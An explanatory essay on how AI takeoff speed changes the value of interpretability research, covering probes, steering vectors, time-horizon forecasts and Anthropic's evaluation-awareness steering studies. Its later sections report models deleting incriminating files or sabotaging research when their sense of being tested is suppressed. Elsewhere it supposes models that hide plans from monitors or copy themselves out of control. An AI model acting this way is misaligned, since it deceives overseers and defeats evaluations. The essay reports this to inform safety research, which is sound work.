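# How Takeoff Speed Changes the Value of Interpretability Research

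## Takeoff speed and interpretability: the two ideas and how they meet

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour, chiefly by examining the numbers the model computes internally. Part of its purpose is safety. A model could behave well in every test while pursuing an aim its developers would reject, and examining its internals might expose that aim before it causes harm. Researchers improve interpretability tools by trying them on real models and finding out where they fail. Takeoff speed matters because it strongly affects how much of this practice they get on models resembling the dangerous ones.

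### Speed, continuity and timelines

Takeoff speed is the amount of calendar time the period takes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its classic form in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, with three cases that AI Impacts, a research group, lists: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom also offered a simple model, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 6* restates:

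Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once AI does much of the work on AI, the effort grows as the system gets smarter. Growth is exponential if recalcitrance stays constant and effort is proportional to intelligence, but only linear if recalcitrance rises as fast as effort.

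The debate has since moved to shorter timescales. *Not all short timelines are created equal*, an essay from Planned Obsolescence, describes a fast view in which vastly superhuman AI arrives within months of AI fully automating AI research. In its slow view, the world still becomes unrecognisable in a matter of years after science is automated. "Slow" now means years and "fast" means months or less, so most of the disagreement falls within Bostrom's "moderate" case.

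Both ends of the period are hard to pin down, so Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an economic test. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so even in a slow takeoff, world output would grow faster than at any time in modern economic history. The test fits a historical pattern in which world output doubles over some number of years only after doubling over a period four times as long. AI Impacts looked for exceptions and found only two likely ones, both before 3000 BC.

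Output is a doubtful measure of what matters here, though. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI can develop gradually but have little effect on total output until late. Suppose AI makes up 0.1% of the world economy and grows tenfold every year while everything else stands still. Total output rises by about 1% in the first year, 9% in the second and 82% in the third, and more than quintuples in the fourth. The AI sector grows at a steady rate throughout, but this counts as a fast takeoff because no four-year doubling of total output comes before the first one-year doubling.

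The more serious objection is that danger may come before growth. Speeding up the whole economy requires cheap AI, new products and new factories. A single very expensive system might be able to escape human control, or help a faction seize power, without any of these. Similarly, European powers ruled most of the Americas by 1700, well before world output rose above its old trend. For interpretability, the useful quantity is the length of the window between the first models that show a dangerous tendency in weak form and the first that could do irreversible harm with it. This window is much harder to measure than output, and it could close while growth still looks normal.

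Continuity, which is separate from speed, concerns whether ability rises in small steps or in jumps. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, define it relative to inputs. On their definition, general ability makes no large jumps so long as computing power and research effort increase gradually. They deliberately assume no limit on progress per calendar year, because AI systems that do research could make those inputs surge. Cotra and Piper, in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, argue that a lab whose AI can fully replace its employees could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold, and might then reach vastly superhuman systems in under a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which rises continuously but very steeply.

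A takeoff might go from human-level ability to something far beyond it in ten models, each a modest improvement on the last. This would take five years if a new model arrived every six months, but only about five months if one arrived every two weeks. The steps are the same size in both cases, but researchers have far less time with each model in the second. A takeoff can also be discontinuous and slow, with one large leap followed by years of little progress.

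Much writing on takeoff confuses speed with smoothness, because "slow" became shorthand for "smooth". Raemon (2024), in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, objects that a smooth takeoff might well finish sooner, since AI contributes to AI development throughout, not only near the end. Smooth growth in ability also doesn't guarantee smooth change in behaviour. For example, a model that could hide only 95% of a forbidden plan has good reason not to try it, but a slightly better model that is confident of hiding all of it may have no such reason.

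Timelines, finally, are how long it will be until takeoff begins or until AI reaches some named level. People often assume that short timelines imply a fast takeoff, but the two can come apart. Sam Altman (2023), in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement of strategy by OpenAI's chief executive, laid the possibilities out as a two-by-two matrix and reported that many at the company thought short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest quadrant. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that is generally smarter than humans in Altman's usage; other writers set the bar lower.)

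Short timelines and slow takeoff might go together partly because of compute overhang, a stock of unused chips, or of money for chips, that developers could suddenly put into AI. A larger overhang makes a larger jump possible. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023) reconstructs OpenAI's case without fully accepting it. It suggests that overhang was low at the time of writing and could build up later, for instance during a ban on large training runs. Its other main argument is that a few leading labs could agree to slow down more easily than a larger, more varied group.

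One reader replied that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, so no company can just choose a slow takeoff. Planned Obsolescence also predicts the opposite correlation, with slower takeoffs probably following longer timelines. Short timelines and slow takeoff also appear to go together partly because of how forecasters define AGI. A forecaster who sets a low bar for AGI puts the start of takeoff earlier, which makes takeoff longer without changing the predicted events. The combination is possible, but the case that short timelines cause slow takeoffs is fairly weak.

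### What interpretability tools do

Developers design a training process, and the model's abilities emerge from it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) notes that in almost all cases nobody understands the mechanisms behind those abilities. When a model processes text, it converts the words into long lists of numbers called activations, transforms them through many layers, and computes the next word from the result. White-box methods use these internals, while black-box methods use only the model's inputs, outputs and written reasoning.

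The simplest white-box tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. To build one for truth, a researcher runs the model on a few thousand statements labelled true or false, stores the activation *h* that each produces, and fits a list of weights *w* and a number *b* so that *w·h + b* is high for true statements and low for false ones. A high score on a new statement suggests that the model represents it as true. But Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes pick up correlations, so if the true statements in the training set happened to be shorter than the false ones, the score may reflect length instead.

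A steering vector changes the activations instead of reading them. For example, a researcher can average a model's activations over polite replies and subtract the average over rude ones to get a direction *v*. Replacing *h* with *h + αv* while the model writes should make its replies more polite if *α* is positive and ruder if it is negative. If this works, the researcher has some evidence that the direction affects behaviour, which a probe alone cannot provide.

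Probes and steering vectors both require someone to decide in advance what to look for. Examining the network's individual units, its neurons, one at a time would avoid that, but a single neuron typically responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a second network that rewrites *h* as a much longer list of features *f*, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds an approximation *ĥ* of the original from that list. A common version minimises

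‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*‖*f*‖₁

where the first term penalises poor rebuilding and the second penalises using many features at once. Researchers then collect the passages on which a given feature is active. If they all concern bridges, "bridges" becomes its provisional label.

Circuit tracing goes beyond identifying features to study how a model gets from a question to an answer. It follows the influence of one component on the next through the layers. Researchers break the network into parts, propose a role for each, and test the proposal, for example by altering a part and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network had learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves, rather than adding and carrying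 as a person would. Researchers worked this out only in retrospect. Ambitious interpretability aims for a full account of this kind for whole networks, while pragmatic interpretability focuses on particular safety tasks.

The newest tools are models trained to describe activations in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a copy of the model under study to accept activations as input alongside an ordinary question. They train it on questions with known answers, such as whether a film review is positive or which words came just before. In their example, a model playing the game Taboo steers the user towards the word "tree" without using it. When the researchers insert that model's activations into the oracle and ask about them, the oracle names the secret word. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle a question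 closer to safety, namely whether a model believes it is in an evaluation or in real use. The researchers compare how strongly the oracle favours each answer, and present the options in both orders in case the order affects the result.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) drops the question. One copy of the model turns an activation into a passage of text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original. When Anthropic applied this to its model Claude completing a couplet, the text showed Claude planning to end on "rabbit" before it wrote the word. The rebuilding step is necessary because nobody has correct descriptions of activations to check the text against. Relying on it is also a weakness, since a passage can support a good reconstruction and still contain invented details.

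### Why the length of takeoff matters to these tools

Researchers train a probe or an oracle for a particular model. Karvonen and colleagues trained each of their oracles on one base model and used it only on that model or on versions of it with further training. A new generation of models therefore generally needs new tools, but training them can be quick. An oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took 10 hours of a high-end chip's time, and one for a 70-billion-parameter model took 90. Checking whether the tool's answers are trustworthy is likely to take longer, because researchers need cases where they already know the truth or discover it later by other means. A slow takeoff helps mainly by giving them more time for this checking.

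Suppose a probe for deception misses a lie by a model that is almost capable of serious harm. Engineers catch the lie some other way, work out why the probe missed it, build a better probe and try it on the next model six months later. In a slow takeoff, they can repeat this process several times on models almost as capable as the dangerous ones. In a fast takeoff, with new models every two weeks, the improved probe may not be ready until several more models have been built. Researchers would then have to develop their tools in advance on weaker models and hope they still work on the dangerous ones.

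Shah and colleagues plan for both possibilities. They rely on approximate continuity to test their methods step by step as AI becomes more capable. Because acceleration could leave very little calendar time to notice a problem and react, they also expect AI may have to take on more of the safety work. They favour measures that developers can quickly add to existing training methods, since powerful AI may come soon.

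Timelines determine how much preparation comes before any of this, which gives four scenarios.

| Scenario | Time before takeoff | Time during takeoff | Position of interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines, slow takeoff | Little | Years | Tools start out immature, but researchers can correct them on nearly dangerous models |
| Short timelines, fast takeoff | Little | Months or less | Tools must work much as they stand today |
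| Long timelines, slow takeoff | Ample | Years | Researchers can prepare early and correct later |
| Long timelines, fast takeoff | Ample | Months or less | Tools can mature, but only on much weaker models |

The two slow rows assume that ability grows roughly continuously. If it jumped from harmless to dangerous in a single step, researchers would have no nearly dangerous models on which to correct mistakes, however many years the rest of takeoff lasted.

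## How much time takeoff leaves, and whether it can be extended

How long takeoff lasts depends heavily on what happens once AI systems do most of the research that improves AI. They would write better AI software, which would let developers run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, on the same chips, and those researchers would improve the software again. This software feedback loop needs no new factories, so it could run quickly. But easy improvements tend to come first, which slows the loop because each new improvement takes more research than the last.

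### The software feedback loop

Forecasters sum up the contest between these two effects in one number, *r*, which is how many times software performance doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software performance means how much useful work a developer gets from a fixed stock of chips. If *A* stands for performance and *E* for all the research effort to date, then

*A* ∝ *E*^*r*

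One doubling of *A* requires *E* to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. But once AI does all the research, doubling the software's performance also doubles the monthly output of research. Dividing the extra work by the extra output gives

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is 1.4, the next doubling needs 1.64 times as much research, but the workforce is twice as productive, so the doubling takes about 0.82 times as long and progress speeds up. If *r* is 0.7, it needs 2.69 times as much research and takes about 1.35 times as long, so progress slows down. At *r* = 1, each doubling takes as long as the last. Modest differences in *r* compound over many doublings. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes about 4.9 months when *r* is 1.4 and 8.1 months when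 *r* is 0.7, and the gap widens with each further doubling.

| Doubling | *r* = 1.4 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 4.9 months | 6 months | 8.1 months |
| Fifth | 2.7 months | 6 months | 20 months |
| Tenth | 1 month | 6 months | 87 months |
| All ten together | 2.4 years | 5 years | 27 years |

With *r* at 1.4, the first five doublings take 21 months and the last five take less than eight months. This is bad for interpretability because the whole period is short and because, if the most dangerous abilities arrive late in it, researchers encounter them when models are changing fastest.

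Nobody has measured *r* for a workforce made up entirely of AI researchers, because no such workforce exists yet. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and a co-author at Forethought, a research organisation, estimated that *r* would be between 0.4 and 3.6 when AI takes over AI research. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, and at the top, 0.6 times as long. They combined this range with guesses about how much full automation would initially speed up software progress (2 to 32 times) and how far software could improve before reaching its limits (6 to 16 factors of ten). They then ran the model many times with random values from these ranges. About 60% of runs fit more than three years of AI progress, at its recent pace, into less than one year, and about 20% fit in more than ten.

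These percentages are only as reliable as the ranges assumed for the model's inputs. The estimate of the limits came from interviews about how big the remaining gains might be. Davidson later accepted, in reply to a reader, that the true uncertainty about the limits is much wider than the model's range, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

Davidson's earlier model, from 2023, estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. Its central estimate was about three years. It tied AI's abilities to the computing power used in training, adjusted for software efficiency. The 2025 model is narrower, since it starts later, once AI can already do all AI research, and includes only improvements in software.

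The biggest objection to these models is that research needs chips as well as researchers. AI researchers learn largely by training models and seeing what happens, and a hundred times as many researchers sharing the same chips cannot run a hundred times as many experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives two conditions for an explosion: research labour must substitute well for computing power, and ideas must not become harder to find too quickly. In one version of its estimates, labour and computing power substitute well for each other, but in another, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on leading models, they hardly substitute at all.

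A small bottleneck would be enough to change the outcome. Suppose AI researchers have to wait for chips, so that doubling the software's performance multiplies research output by only 1.41 instead of 2. If *r* is 1.4, the next doubling needs 1.64 times as much research as the last, so it takes 1.64 ÷ 1.41, or 1.16, times as long. The loop slows down, whereas it would have sped up without the bottleneck.

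Those who expect an explosion reply that more capable researchers would choose better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small models. More efficient software would also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. This argument is fairly convincing for ideas that researchers can test at small scale, but weaker for improvements that only show up in the largest models, where one experiment can occupy much of a company's computing power.

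Historical data are unlikely to settle whether *r* is above 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports that past estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models put substantial probability on this, but argues that they rest on weak data and misspecified models. It recommends targeted experiments. A company could, for example, give similar research teams different amounts of computing power and compare their progress.

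Takeoff could still become fast even if the software loop dies out. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes loops in which AI also improves chip technology and, eventually, the whole process of making chips. These loops would start more slowly but could also reach very high speeds. The gradual start would at least give interpretability researchers more time with the first models that show dangerous tendencies.

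### How fast AI was improving in late 2026

Much of the public evidence on the current pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced its best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons had been about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

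Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, had found the same rate but expected it to fall in 2026 or 2027, because developers could not keep rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, once it made up a sizeable share of their computing budgets. That slowdown had not appeared by November. It may still come, and METR's older estimate of a doubling every seven months is a reasonable guess at the slower pace.

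METR also looked for acceleration inside Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The estimate rests mainly on an index of benchmark scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

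METR guessed that AI's help with the research caused about 80% of the speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. It found that AI still could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

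Anthropic's own statements moved in the same direction. In August it reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that one leading indicator in the private version of that report implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the “Risks from automated R&D” section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share offering, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on its overall pace and the future models it expected, not on the measured effect of current ones.

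However, we cannot infer *r* from the speed-up, because the derivation above assumes that AI already does all the research. While people still do part of it, progress can accelerate simply because AI takes over a larger share each year, even if *r* is below 1. In that case, the acceleration would fade after AI had taken over the rest.

### What a time horizon can and cannot predict

Going from 27 hours to a work-year of about 2,000 hours is a 74-fold increase, or about 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about 22 months, until around September 2028. At twice that pace it would take 11 months, and at the older pace of seven months per doubling, about 43. The 11-month case requires further acceleration, because the 3.6-month figure already includes whatever help AI was giving by late 2026.

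*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take on each task, which changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would move the date calculated above by only about four months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives another reason to doubt the horizon estimates. METR's estimate for one model early in 2026 was about 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the test contained few very long tasks.

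Equal multiples of the time horizon may also not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to regular, which is reassuring about recent growth, but it is uncertain whether it stays regular out to 2,000 hours.

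The larger doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times those observed at OpenAI and 41 times those observed at Google. If a similar gap held for tasks completed 50% of the time, reaching the work-year milestone would take about five more doublings, or another 18 months at the current pace. The delay could be longer, because Naam also finds that the task length observed at OpenAI grew more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October.

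Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR tested models' judgement by asking them to design new evaluations, and found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that AI progress had accelerated on three of its four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, so developers can train models on them directly with reinforcement learning.

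All of this concerns ability, but danger also depends on what a model is inclined to do. Two models with the same time horizon could differ completely in whether they would deceive their developers. The success rate a model needs also varies with what it is attempting. A model that tries to sabotage a project unnoticed may need to be right nearly every time, because a single slip could expose it. A model trying to copy itself outside its developer's control might need to succeed only once in many attempts. A time horizon measured at 50% success doesn't describe either case. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues more broadly that benchmark scores can rank models without showing how far apart they are, because a small step on a benchmark may be a large gain in real capability, or the reverse.

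So the 22 months do not measure the time between weakly dangerous models and ones that could do irreversible harm. That period might start well before models can do a year's work, and it might also end before then. The calculation still helps us judge how much models are likely to change while researchers work on their tools.

### From months to rounds of practice

If finding a failure in a tool, repairing it, and testing the repaired version on another model takes three months, a 24-month window allows eight rounds and a four-month window allows one. In the four-month window, researchers can fix the first failure they find, but have only a month left to discover whether the repair holds. What they learn in each round depends on how closely the models they study resemble the dangerous ones.

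The rounds also get harder when progress is faster. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon grows by a factor of 1.8 during a three-month round. At twice the pace, it grows by a factor of 3.2. So in a fast takeoff researchers get fewer rounds, and each revised tool has to work on a model that differs more from the one that exposed the fault. Shorter rounds would help with both problems, and AI systems may shorten them somewhat by speeding up interpretability research.

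In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a race between interpretability and increasingly powerful AI. He hoped for something like a "brain scan" for AI, a check-up with a high chance of finding problems such as deception, power-seeking and weaknesses that let users get round a model's safeguards. He bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within 5 to 10 years, or by 2030 to 2035. But he warned that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

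Reliably detecting most problems is easier than the full scan, which is presumably why it could be achieved years earlier. Researchers would still have little time. If the deadline is the end of 2027, those starting in December 2026 have 13 months, enough for four three-month rounds. Over that period, time horizons would grow about twelvefold at the current pace, to more than 300 hours. The tools would have to be reliable on models far more capable than any researchers could practise on at the start.

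The full scan looks likely to come even later. Amodei's estimate of 5 to 10 years from his essay puts it in April 2030 at the earliest. That is about 19 months after AI reaches work-year tasks at the current pace, and about 30 months after it does so at twice that pace. The scan could come first only at the older pace of one doubling every seven months, which would put work-year tasks in mid-2030, just after the earliest date for the scan. Amodei's estimate was a personal bet rather than a measured trend, and serious danger may not start at a work-year horizon. But for the scan to arrive first, either interpretability has to move faster than Amodei expected or AI has to slow down.

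### Lengthening the window

Amodei proposed using export controls on chips to gain time for interpretability research. If the controls kept the United States and other democracies one or two years ahead of China, those countries could use part of that lead to improve interpretability before building the most powerful systems. He thought competition would make any slowdown essentially impossible without such a lead.

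These figures are mildly encouraging for this plan. Twelve extra months would allow four more rounds of refinement, and 24 would allow eight. A two-year lead would also cover the 19-month gap between work-year tasks and the earliest date for a full scan, but a one-year lead would not. Neither would be nearly long enough if the scan took until 2035.

But a lead may give less time than its length suggests, because the acceleration that makes extra time so valuable also helps followers catch up faster. Suppose the leader is 12 months ahead when time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, so its best model has about ten times the follower's horizon. If the leader pauses and the follower's own AI researchers help it improve twice as fast, the follower closes the gap in six months, which is enough for two rounds instead of four.

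Chip controls might give American companies a lead over Chinese ones, but they do nothing about the race among the American companies themselves. Any company that paused to work on its interpretability tools would lose ground to the others unless they paused too. A national lead is therefore useful only if some agreement or rule lets the companies slow down together.

A one-year pause is much more useful once researchers have nearly dangerous models to practise on than it is before then. To use a lead well, a developer therefore has to notice when this window has opened and pause before it closes.

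By late 2026 company leaders were discussing limits more openly. Brinsa writes that in September Amodei urged AI companies to slow down because AI systems were doing more and more of the work of creating their successors. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, 2026). Each company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing a limit. Such an agreement could avoid the problem of a fixed lead running out, because the extra time would last as long as the safeguards took. A developer whose interpretability tools kept failing would have to keep working on them.

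An agreement like this needs a measure of ability that everyone accepts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. Companies can calculate perplexity easily, and it does not depend on anyone's choice of tasks.

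On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing the company's own perplexity figures and offering to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that using it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is particularly serious for interpretability. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress on tasks with checkable answers, and it could make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore let companies train much more dangerous models without giving researchers more time to study them.

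## Slow takeoff: refining tools on models that are nearly dangerous

A slow takeoff gives interpretability researchers several rounds of practice on nearly dangerous models. Each round starts when a developer tests a new model and notices troubling behaviour, or results that are too good to trust. Researchers try their tools on the model and compare the readings with other evidence, such as its training data or how it behaves when they change the prompt. When the two conflict, they work out whether the tool missed something, responded to something irrelevant or damaged the model. Then they repair the tool and test it on the next model, because the repair may work only on the model that exposed the fault.

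### Is time during takeoff worth more than time before it?

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow, continuous takeoff would let researchers experiment on very powerful systems, so most of the useful safety work might happen then. Governments also tend to regulate what they have already seen, and people adapt to AI partly by using it. On this view, it could make sense to give up time now for more time later. A leading company might do well to reduce compute overhang by using up spare chips and money early, even though this brings takeoff forward.

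Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how many late months the pause would lose and how much more valuable they are than early ones. One reader of the essay guessed that a six-month pause now would lose about three months later, because chips would keep improving during the pause and speed up AI progress afterward. At that rate, the pause is worthwhile unless a late month is worth more than two early ones. Another reader thought late months were ten times as valuable for alignment research, because the field had seemed stuck before OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and some of its early assumptions had turned out wrong. The pause would then gain six months of early research and lose the equivalent of thirty. Both numbers are guesses, and the pause would be worthwhile if late months were only 1.5 times as valuable.

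Someone else compared two possible worlds. In the first, the technology allows a fast takeoff and alignment is hard, and speeding up lowers the chance of survival from 1% to 0%. In the second, unused chips and money matter a lot and alignment is merely tricky, and speeding up raises the chance from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, speeding up raises the average chance from 3% to 25%. But nearly all of the gain comes from assuming a tenfold improvement in the more hopeful world, which is the point in dispute.

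One commenter doubted that society could adapt even to a slow takeoff, but a small research field can change course much faster than a society. A harder problem for interpretability is that people may be unable to judge models smarter than themselves. Another commenter argued that such a model might notice a test from the first question, so people would have to outwit it or examine its internals directly. Interpretability therefore becomes more necessary as takeoff goes on, but also harder to improve, because researchers can correct a tool only when they have another way to check its results. The most valuable months are probably those when models are capable enough to show a dangerous tendency but still weak enough for people to catch them by other means.

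### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 study

Anthropic had such an opportunity when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. It gave the model 100 artificial scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence of its own misconduct while nobody was logging its actions. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, had misbehaved about 11% of the time, while Sonnet 4.5 never did. But the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's report on the model's testing, reports that Sonnet 4.5 also wrote in more than 80% of cases that the scenario looked like a test. Its score of zero might mean that it was well behaved, or only that it behaved well when it thought it was being tested.

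Researchers could not have done this study on earlier models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a strategy essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, notes that people had theorised for years about models changing their behaviour when tested, but had seen almost none of it before 2025, apart from models occasionally remarking that a question looked like a test. Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested reveals nothing if the model has none. Researchers could have trained a weaker model to act differently when tested, but then they would have been studying a flaw they had introduced themselves.

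Anthropic looked for directions in the model's activations that represented this awareness, and subtracted them. To get one direction, the researchers recorded the activation at the end of the prompt "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted the activation for the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". They then used the difference as a steering vector, subtracting it at every position in the text. They chose its strength by trial and error so that it changed behaviour without making the model produce gibberish. They built four directions from pairs of prompts and took ten more from sparse autoencoders, including features labelled "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Four of these ten had become more active on such tests as training went on.

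Subtracting any of the fourteen directions made Sonnet 4.5 voice suspicion less often. Subtracting some of them also made it misbehave, in up to 8–9% of the scenarios. In one scenario, the model normally refused to delete incriminating files during a maintenance window. When the researchers suppressed a direction for being tested, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. The effect varied widely between sets of tests.

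| Test | Sonnet 4.5 voices suspicion | Misbehaviour normally | Misbehaviour with awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the result. When Anthropic subtracted ten randomly chosen features at the same strength, voiced suspicion fell by less and the model did not misbehave. The 8–9% figure needs some care because it is the highest of fourteen results, most of which were between 0 and 5%. With only 100 scenarios, it is also too close to Sonnet 4's 11% to show that the new model was safer. The research sabotage tests are better evidence of improvement, since Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of them.

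The main confounder is that the subtracted direction may affect how ethically the model behaves. If a direction combined "this is a test" with "behave ethically", subtracting it would weaken both. The model would then misbehave even if it would never do so in a situation it believed was real. Anthropic could not rule this out, but thought it unlikely because the pairs of prompts did not mention good or bad behaviour and the features did not seem to concern ethics. The DeepMind team also doubted that this had happened.

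This defence is reasonable but incomplete. A model that is less suspicious may also be less careful, even if no direction encodes ethics. When the steered model deleted the files, it did not reason aloud about the deletion, as unsteered models usually do when they misbehave. Anthropic suggested that the steering might have pushed it into taking every available action without much thought, or made it reason worse. The study is good evidence that the original result of zero depended partly on the model recognising tests, but it does not measure how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real situations.

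Other evidence suggests that the model had genuinely improved. Zvi points out in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that it also did better in situations that could easily arise in ordinary use, where it could not tell that it was being tested.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also reports that the study's best method was a direction built from a single pair of prompts. Researchers had worked for years on sparse autoencoders, partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions, but the autoencoders did not beat this simple method. Researchers would have struggled to discover that without a model that actually had the problem.

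### New tools within a year

The Sonnet 4.5 study started from suspicions the model stated, but a model might suspect a test without saying so. Natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into text and check the text by rebuilding the activation from it, can detect some of this unstated suspicion. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used them to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it.

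The researchers sampled 50 points from each of the model's responses and counted the response as aware if any of the 50 explanations mentioned a test. On ordinary coding work, this method flagged 2 of 50 conversations, both about designing evaluations. On 10 of 16 evaluations, it flagged more than 5% of responses, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion.

Anthropic reused the steering method in the Opus 4.6 audit, completing one cycle. It subtracted directions for being under test at increasing strengths. Opus 4.6 showed noticeable awareness in only three of nine alignment evaluations, and in all three its voiced and silent suspicion both fell steadily as the steering grew stronger. The method therefore carried over to a later model, and a quite different tool confirmed that it reduced awareness. The confounder remains, because subtracting a direction can reduce awareness and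 also change something else.

On a blackmail scenario, the new measure detected less awareness of being tested than the model openly expressed, apparently because 50 points from a very long response often missed the passage that mentioned the test. The percentages are useful only for comparisons, since a reading of 20% does not mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being in a test.

The autoencoders were at least as useful for finding out why the model did odd things. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Russian appeared in the explanations even before the model reached the word "vodka", the first plausible clue in the prompt. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, and later found such examples.

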